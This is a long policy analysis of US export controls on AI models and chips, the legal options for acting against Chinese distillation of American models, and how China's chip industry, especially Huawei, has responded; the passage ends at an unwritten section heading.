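American courts have treated computer code as speech in export cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over a professor's encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Requiring the government's permission before publication is a prior restraint, which courts view with particular suspicion. Model weights are a harder case. People can learn how a program works by reading its source code but learn little from reading a model's billions of numbers, so a court might see weights as more like a machine than speech.

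The objection is stronger for a model's answers, which are ordinary text that people ask for and read. Legion made a related claim in its complaint, that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials". The Berman Amendment stops the president from restricting such materials under the emergency law behind most American sanctions. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such provision, so Legion would have to show that the Berman Amendment still applies or argue from the Constitution instead.

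The outcome would then depend largely on whose rights were at stake. Foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke the First Amendment, so a rule that stopped Anthropic from serving military units in China would probably survive. But the June order also cut off Americans and foreigners living in the United States, who do have free-speech rights. The government could argue that it was controlling a capability, such as writing exploit code, rather than speech. A court might accept that argument for working exploit code, but would be unlikely to accept it for all the other answers that the shutdown blocked.

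### Options for a narrower rule

BIS could control only the weights, using an entry like 4E091 but based on measured capability instead of training compute. This option has the soundest legal basis and would not affect ordinary customers. It would do nothing about distillation or coding help, and it would require licences for some of the foreign researchers American developers depend on. Rozenshtein warns that it could keep out the people best placed to fix a model's safeguards. An exemption for vetted employees, like the one Lutnick granted on 26 June, would solve most of that problem.

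Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. An entry for models would have to state technical criteria, so every developer could tell in advance whether its next model was covered. Listing a model would not make a query to it an export, so BIS would probably also need the Remote Access Security Act to control API access.

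BIS could instead restrict particular users. The weapons rule that it mentioned in 2009, section 744.6, now also restricts American support for military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. It can apply even to a service that exports nothing. A letter based on this rule could have barred Anthropic from serving those users, or front companies that BIS named, without affecting anyone in Denmark or Ohio. That restriction would fit the fear that Lutnick gave as his reason. But intelligence services hide their identities, so how well such a rule works depends on the information BIS shares with developers.

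A broader rule could cover customers located in China or owned by Chinese companies. Developers could comply with it much more easily than with a test of individual nationality, since Anthropic already screens customers by location and ownership under its own policy. The rule would put OpenAI and Google under the same restriction as Anthropic, which Anthropic would welcome. But most of these customers have nothing to do with military intelligence, so section 744.22 would be a poor basis for the rule, and BIS would again need Congress to grant it power over remote access.

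To prevent dangerous answers, the government could require safeguards instead of restricting who can use a model. A developer might need a licence to serve foreigners only if tests with the safeguards on showed that its model gave more help with cyberattacks than models already available. By Anthropic's account, the bypass Amazon found would not have met that threshold. Such tests take time, whereas Anthropic got its letter on a Friday evening and had to act that night. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had first told the company the facts behind its concern and given it a chance to fix the problem. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the standards and the process into law. Such a law could require the department to share those facts and allow time for a fix before it acts.

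## Other laws that reach covert access and copying

If answering a query is not an export, an American developer needs some other law to act against a Chinese company that uses its models without permission. It would have a reasonable case under some laws, but would struggle to collect damages or enforce an order in China. As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued a Chinese one over distillation.

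### Breach of contract

A developer that sues for breach of contract has to prove that the defendant accepted its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. The breach is the easiest to prove, since Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. Acceptance is harder, because the person who accepted the terms was often a reseller using an invented name. To sue DeepSeek, for example, the developer would have to show that the reseller was acting for DeepSeek or that DeepSeek knowingly induced the breach. It would also have to estimate the sales it lost to the model trained on its outputs.

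Copyright law might block part of a contract claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims against a company that had copied posts from X, because X was using its terms to claim copyright-like control over text it did not own. A ban in an AI company's terms on training with its model's answers could face the same objection. A ban on fake accounts is safer because it concerns access rather than copying.

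China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments, and its courts have enforced only a few American ones. A lawsuit is therefore a bigger threat to Alibaba, which has customers and assets in many countries, than to DeepSeek, which has little outside China to seize.

### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, punishes people who intentionally use a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone allowed to use a system does not break this law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary trained a model on answers from an OpenAI account in its own name, it would probably break its contract with OpenAI but not the Act.

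According to IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*, misrepresenting credentials or evading access controls could create liability, while ordinary breaches of terms typically do not. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. Banning an account could therefore help a developer in a later case against a customer who returns under another name, and evidence of stolen API keys would help even more.

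Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that computer-fraud charges may fit distillation campaigns better than trade-secret charges. But China does not extradite its citizens, so indicting an engineer in Hangzhou would do little beyond making it risky for them to travel abroad. Prosecutors would have a better chance against resellers in countries that cooperate with the United States.

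### Trade secrets and economic espionage

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner can sue someone who acquires it by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. Model weights would easily qualify, but a distiller gets only the model's outputs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, writes that these outputs are not trade secrets, and that companies would struggle to prove the link between the outputs taken and the new model's abilities.

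The first objection may be too strong. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking enough of these quotes could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. By analogy, a developer could argue that millions of answers reveal something secret about its model. The argument is stronger for hidden reasoning, which the developer tries to keep from customers. Proving what the distiller gained from it would still be hard.

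The Economic Espionage Act makes trade-secret theft a crime, with heavier penalties if the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The American agencies' judgement that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns does not establish what the engineers intended. Prosecutors could more easily bring a charge of ordinary commercial theft, which requires no link to a government.

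These laws can hurt a Chinese company that does business abroad. In 2020, a jury ordered Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, to pay Motorola $765 million for stealing source code and other documents, though the courts later reduced the award. But Hytera sold radios in the United States, and Motorola could point to the stolen files. An American developer would have neither advantage in suing a company that distilled its model and operates mainly in China.

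### Copyright in a model's answers

Copyright is probably the weakest claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author, so text that Claude writes on its own probably has no copyright. Even if such text were copyrighted, Anthropic and OpenAI would be suing over rights they had already assigned to the customer.

They would also have to overcome the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission and which American developers rely on themselves. In 2025, a federal judge accepted it for Anthropic's training on books it had bought, though not for keeping pirated copies. Another judge rejected it that year in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a start-up had copied a legal publisher's material to build a competing product. *Ross* is closer to distillation, but an American developer that relied on it would help the authors and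 publishers suing American developers.

### The Entity List

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without proving a crime. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against American security or foreign-policy interests, or might do so. The public accusations probably meet this standard.

But a listing restricts only items covered by the Export Administration Regulations. It can stop a chip shipment, but on BIS's published reasoning it does not stop a company from querying a model. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, yet Anthropic says the company was still querying Claude on a large scale in mid-2026.

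Listing DeepSeek or Moonshot AI would mainly affect their access to chips. Just Security recommends a presumption of denial for both, which would override the more lenient H200 policy. A listing would not by itself stop them from renting chips through intermediaries, though the November rule on data centres now restricts much of that business.

Politics has been a bigger obstacle to listing companies than evidence. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration had still not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. That does not appear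 to have changed by early December. BIS listed an Alibaba subsidiary in November, but over chips.

### The affiliates rule

A listed company can also set up a new subsidiary. Research by the risk-intelligence company Kharon, cited by Just Security, found that Chinese technology companies had created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. In September 2025, BIS responded with the affiliates rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Listed owners' stakes are added together, so 30% and 20% would be enough.

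The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China matched this by extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

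The government's rules and the companies' own rules ask different questions about ownership:

| Rule | Which owners matter | Test | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS affiliates rule | Companies on the Entity List and certain other government lists | 50% or more, added together | No |
| BIS rule on rented chips | Any company headquartered in China or another covered country | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | Yes |
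| Anthropic's policy | People and organisations in unsupported regions | Majority ownership or control | Yes |
| OpenAI's usage policies | None | What the customer does with the model | Yes |

If DeepSeek opened a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, Anthropic's policy would bar it. The affiliates rule would not cover the subsidiary, even if the rule were in force, because DeepSeek is not listed. If in force, the rule would cover a joint venture split equally between Zhipu and a French company, but Anthropic's policy would bar the venture only if Zhipu controlled it.

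The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods. Exporters already need a licence to send advanced chips to any Chinese-headquartered company or its subsidiaries. The rule would also require a licence for the ordinary servers, software and components that a listed company's subsidiary can now often buy without one.

### Sanctions under emergency powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and forbid Americans from dealing with the people or companies responsible. These sanctions can cover services as well as goods, so they avoid the argument over whether querying a model counts as an export. If the Treasury put DeepSeek on its main blacklist, DeepSeek's American property would be frozen and American companies could not sell it model access. They could face civil penalties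 even for unknowing sales, which would give them a strong reason to check their customers. The sanctions would also cover any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted people or companies.

Just Security argues for using this power in stages. Once the developers are on the Entity List, the president would forbid American cloud companies from supplying them with training compute, and sanction individual engineers and the resellers who run fake accounts. He would block all dealings with the developers only if they continued. Starting with the harshest measure would invite Chinese retaliation and leave less to bargain with. The Center for Data Innovation is more sceptical and warns that developers with state support may accept the sanctions and carry on.

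Sanctions would also have to comply with the Berman Amendment, IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which bars even indirect restrictions on them. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on it to block the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A Chinese company could argue, as Legion LegalTech did, that Claude's answers are informational materials.

The government would have a good reply, because the Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exemption to materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, and Claude writes its answers on request. Fraud also makes the case less like ordinary publishing. The exemption would be a bigger problem for the government if it tried to stop Americans from downloading DeepSeek's published weights, because those already exist and anyone can get them.

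### Identifying cloud customers

American cloud companies, unlike banks, have no general duty to identify their customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. The department does not appear to have finalised it.

The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. That includes rented chips, but probably not an API like Claude's. The rule would therefore have done more about Chinese companies training models on American servers than about distillation.

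The Remote Access Security Act would also require American cloud providers to check who their customers are, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Identity checks would catch careless users, but a reseller could still provide a real person's passport and a Singapore address.

### Bills and executive action against distillation

The most direct proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the querying does any one of the following:

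- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

Officials could infer the queries' purpose from evidence such as their volume, their focus on particular skills, or their timing relative to another model's development. This would make cases much easier to prove than under trade-secret law.

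The bill would give the government 180 days to assess who had carried out such attacks or supplied fake accounts. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could use IEEPA to block their property. A committee of agencies would also vote on adding companies and their affiliates to the Entity List. As introduced, the bill requires that vote only for attacks that occur after the assessment is complete, so the 2026 campaigns could lead to sanctions but would not trigger a vote on their own.

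The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0, according to The Lobby. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, and in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

The definition of an attack is so broad that, under the third test, a customer who used a real name and paid the full price could be an attacker just for breaking a company's terms. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) objects that these terms are private contracts that companies often change. Maldonado would count something as an attack only if it involved both account fraud and systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence before naming a company, and to protect academic and security research. These changes seem sensible, since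 the worst alleged campaigns would still meet the narrower definition. War on the Rocks similarly favours sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself.

Other bills would do less to punish distillers. The AI Cyber Defense Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using many Chinese models and models substantially derived from them, including through distillation. The House had passed its own version by mid-October, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

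The White House has mostly offered to help companies defend against distillation. In an April 2026 memo, it promised to share information about attacks, coordinate companies, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold distillers accountable. An article in Lawfare compared these steps to ineffective American responses to 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. In July, the White House publicly accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*), but no sanctions appear to have followed. Zhou notes that David Sacks has suggested that better technical defences by the companies could make government action less urgent.

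### Selling training data to Chinese developers

Chinese developers can also buy American help legally. American companies such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor sell training data written by experts, and simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise real jobs. A simulated workplace might imitate an office messaging system, give the agent tasks and automatically check whether it completed them. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) puts the price of a detailed copy of a messaging system like Slack at about $300,000.

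Dagher cites reporting that six leading Chinese developers together spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. By comparison, all the exchanges Anthropic counted in September would have cost about $24 million at list price, assuming 5,000 output tokens each. Price is a poor measure of usefulness, but this legal trade in data could plausibly matter as much as distillation. SemiAnalysis wrote in January that Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving models from Moonshot and Z.AI.

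Existing law covers little of this trade. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China under IEEPA, but it excludes data that does not relate to individuals. Export law may cover some sales, since a practice environment is software. An American vendor would seem to need a licence to send one to Zhipu, but not to a developer that is not on the Entity List. The vendor might avoid the requirement by running the environment on its own servers and letting the customer connect remotely.

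Dagher proposes an executive order extending the Justice Department's program to AI training data. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owned their other customers and what the data was for. To avoid conflicting with the Berman Amendment and the First Amendment, the rule would cover custom work for a client but not datasets available to the public.

This rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on distillation, because a data company has a handful of large customers, while Anthropic has millions of users. Data companies also employ thousands of contractors, who could earn rewards for reporting violations. Chinese developers would struggle to replace these companies quickly. Four American companies have more than 75% of the market by one industry count, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found "almost no data industry" in China when he visited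 its leading developers in spring 2026.

Chinese companies might eventually replace the American data vendors, as Jensen Huang predicts for chips. Many of the experts who write the data are freelancers, so a Chinese-backed company in Singapore could hire them directly. If the reporting is right, the rule would cost American vendors at least $500 million a year in sales. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would delay Chinese models.

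## How China has responded

A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic designers, so it could speed up the growth of the industry that the controls target. The controls on chipmaking tools and memory slow that growth by limiting how many chips those designers can make. So far, the shortage of tools and memory has slowed the industry more than the extra demand has helped it, but that could change around 2030.

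### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang's argument is mostly about software. Developers write AI programs for a particular family of chips, and many of them use CUDA, the programming platform Nvidia introduced in 2006. Moving a large project to another company's chips can take months. Chinese developers who use CUDA find its faults, write tools for it and help pay for Nvidia's research. If they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, he argues, they will do this for Huawei instead.

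Huang's main example is 5G, the mobile network technology. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he described how foreign restrictions left Huawei a billion Chinese phone users to itself. The company grew large at home, then sold its equipment to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. He repeated the comparison in remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

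Some American officials agree with him. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

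Huang's claim that America needs the revenue from China is the weaker half of his case. In May 2025 he valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, about three times what Nvidia had earned there in its previous financial year. But Nvidia cannot make enough chips for its existing customers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and reports that it is still reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because supplies are short. A chip sold to China may therefore mostly replace a sale elsewhere.

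### Whether Beijing would have done it anyway

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) argues that China's drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip controls. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American restrictions. On this view, selling chips would subsidise Chinese industry without changing its direction.

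China was working to make its own chips years before the US imposed broad export controls on them in 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, set a target of making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chip for training AI models in October 2018, seven months before the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the company on the Entity List and four years before the broad controls.

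This history shows what Beijing wanted, but companies such as Alibaba and Tencent kept buying Nvidia chips because they were better. The government could subsidise Huawei's chips much more easily than it could make anyone rely on them. The controls gave these companies a commercial reason to rely on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, this could help Huawei improve its software, because developers running demanding models on its chips would expose faults for Huawei to fix, and the better software would attract more developers. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way.

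The controls probably sped up Huawei's software development and sales growth. Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei based that comparison on its own data, but the claim is plausible given how few chips Nvidia has been able to sell there.

### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much larger because each Nvidia chip is several times faster. Huawei's projected 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

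These estimates are uncertain. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2026. Huawei's main chips contain two dies each, so that would make about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's higher figure is more recent and matches The Wall Street Journal's reporting on Huawei's expected shipments.

Cambricon, the best-known Chinese chip designer other than Huawei, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese output by computing power, which implies that all Chinese designers together will make the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s this year. China had the equivalent of roughly two million at the end of 2025, based on the smuggling estimate discussed earlier. On paper, domestic chips would increase the country's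 supply by about half in a single year, though their output would be tiny compared with Nvidia's.

Huawei's output is nearly doubling every year, but Epoch AI expects the computing power Nvidia ships to double every year too, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If Huawei starts at 4% of Nvidia's output and both companies double every year, Huawei stays at 4%. Huang told the CSIS audience that China will soon catch up because its chip industry doubles every year while the rest of the world's grows by 20% to 30%, but the relevant comparison is with Nvidia's AI chips.

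### Why Huawei cannot make more

The first obstacle is lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker, cannot sell them to China. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, uses older machines and has to print fine layers in several passes, which is slower and causes more errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC.

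Errors are especially costly on large chips. If defects fall at random, a die with twice the area has to avoid twice as many of them. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, of which 70% work. At the same defect rate, the share of working dies of 800 square millimetres would be:

0.7^(800 / 137) ≈ 12%

Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to about 400 in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. On the same assumption, the share of dies that work rises from 18% to 35%. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies, even though each holds fewer circuits.

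High-bandwidth memory is currently an even tighter limit. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Chinese companies had acquired 13 million stacks of it from abroad. Samsung shipped seven million of these in the month between BIS announcing its memory controls and enforcing them. The stockpile should run out this year, and CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has only begun to produce the memory itself.

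Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Units | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The foreign stockpile and smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

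Only about one chip in six contains Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but the table also shows that Huawei partly worked around the shortage. When a model answers a question, reading the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer depends more on memory speed. Huawei built the 950PR for reading prompts, where slower memory does less harm, and saved its fast memory for the 950DT, which writes the answers. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would be unable to make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory.

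Even so, the memory controls seem to have had a large effect. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough fast memory for every die SMIC could supply, over three times as many as Epoch AI estimates it will make. The true effect may be smaller, because Patel and colleagues want stricter memory controls and their forecast for 2026 was too pessimistic about Huawei.

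The chip ban increases demand for Huawei's chips, but it cannot do much to raise Huawei's output in the short run because supply is so limited. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company has admitted it cannot meet demand. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, Huawei would have to charge less but could probably still sell every chip it made.

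Higher prices give Huawei more money for new factories, so the chip ban could increase output in later years. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing two years earlier. Feith complains that Japanese and Dutch companies still sell China much of the equipment it needs. If those sales continue, the extra revenue from the ban will help Huawei build factories that could eventually end China's need for the banned chips.

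Epoch AI doubts this will happen by 2030. It estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be around 1% of Nvidia's if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But that would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, which is why Rhodium Group's forecasts of the compute gap depend so heavily on the speed of Chinese production.

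The controls have also pushed Huawei towards methods they do not cover. One is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits instead of printing finer circuits. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per unit of area. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip with stacked circuits until 2030, because large chips are harder to stack and cool.

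### Which models run on Chinese chips

Chinese developers mostly use domestic chips to serve customers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times. On Epoch AI's figures, that is half the 950DTs Huawei will make this year. Together they would do as much arithmetic as about 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model already runs on several Ascend systems, Tao reports, and Z.AI serves customers on Chinese chips at a similar scale.

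Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. A 950DT can therefore be a reasonable purchase for generating a model's answers even when Nvidia chips are available.

Training on Chinese chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia. In September 2026, leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia for training. Huawei's software is less mature than CUDA, and a fault in one part of a large cluster can hold up thousands of other chips.

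A few Chinese companies do train large models on Chinese chips. In 2025, Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own chips. The training run reached 30% of the chips' peak speed, compared with roughly 40% for a typical large run. The speech-recognition company iFlytek also says it trains its Spark models on Chinese hardware. These examples show that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but Huawei's engineers know the chips better than any customer does, and neither company's models are among the strongest in China.

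Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips through one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. A Huawei version with 8,192 chips is due by the end of 2026. Distant chips in the larger system have to share connections, so its real speed will depend on how well software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to determine that speed.

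### Beijing's pressure on buyers

The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed it. In July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The Financial Times reported that officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, partly because Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting.

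In September 2025, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China, according to the same newspaper. Reuters reported in November that the government had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Some data centres that were less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips.

Beijing continued this policy with the H200. Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, and told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling every H200 its licences covered. Feith suggests that some officials may want to force Chinese developers to rely on Huawei, some may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and some may think that China already gets better chips through smuggling and remote access.

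This is a serious problem for Huang's argument, because the United States cannot make China dependent on chips that Beijing refuses to let in. Huang could reply that Washington caused the refusal. It allowed H20 sales, stopped them, and allowed them again within four months, and no government would want its industry to depend on such an unreliable supplier. That is a good reason to think the dependence strategy would have worked better before 2022, but not that it would work now, since one more decision to sell would not restore the lost trust.

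China's private companies are more enthusiastic about American chips than their government is. Suppliers sought permission to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the licensing records described earlier. When Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026, a Chinese telecoms analyst told Tao that companies would have to revise their plans and that a long halt could speed up their move to domestic chips.

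### What the controls did to companies

Economists have measured the cost to American sellers better than the effect on Chinese progress. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, compares otherwise similar American companies with and without Chinese customers that had come under export controls.

After adjusting for market movements, the affected suppliers' shares lost about 2.5% of their value, or $130 billion in total. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

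These results support Huang's complaint that controls hurt American companies, but they don't apply well to AI chips in 2026. Losing a customer hurts a company much less if others are waiting to buy the same product, as Nvidia's other customers are. The damage is probably greater for makers of chipmaking equipment, because foreign competitors can take their Chinese business. Patel and colleagues found that many important Japanese suppliers get well over 40% of their revenue from China.

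Huawei is the clearest example of how a Chinese company has responded. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after American controls cut off its supply of advanced phone chips and it sold its budget phone brand. It still kept research spending at about 142 billion yuan, so research rose from 16% of revenue to 22%. By 2024 it was spending about 180 billion yuan a year on research, and its revenue had almost recovered. The controls badly damaged its business for several years but did not reduce its research spending. Huawei is a poor guide to what happens to smaller companies, though, because it is unusually large and has strong government support.

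### Getting more out of each chip

Chinese developers have also reduced the amount of computing their models need. One method is the mixture of experts, in which a model has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so it needs about one eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. All its parameters must still fit in memory, which is why fast memory is so valuable to Chinese developers.

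Another method is sparse attention. A conventional model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text. For 128,000 tokens, each layer of the model makes about:

128,000² ÷ 2 ≈ 8.2 billion comparisons

In a model released in September 2025, DeepSeek added a small component that quickly scores the earlier tokens and picks the 2,048 most relevant. The main calculation then needs at most:

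128,000 × 2,048 ≈ 262 million comparisons

That is about 31 times fewer. Total computation falls by less than that, because the scoring also takes some computation and the rest of the model needs as much as before. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it introduced the method.

The controls probably influenced how hard Chinese developers worked on efficiency more than which methods they discovered. Scarcity was surely an incentive, as the Futurum Group analyst Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov, but any developer wants to cut its costs, and American researchers had published early versions of both ideas before 2022.

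Efficiency also has a commercial benefit. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that recent GLM and Kimi models perform reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, foreign customers can run the model themselves. The developer then doesn't need chips to serve them, and they worry less about sending their data to China. The publicity also attracts researchers, and low prices put pressure on American competitors that charge for access to closed models.

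Open weights can help Huawei too. Programmers outside DeepSeek can adapt its models to Ascend chips, and Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may share details of their designs with Huawei more readily than secretive American companies would. Huang fears that China will then export a complete package of models, software and chips. Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it has few chips to spare because it cannot meet demand at home.

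With this strategy, the developer loses revenue and competitors can study its work. The Chinese government also loses control of the technology, which has begun to worry officials.

### China's own limits on AI exports

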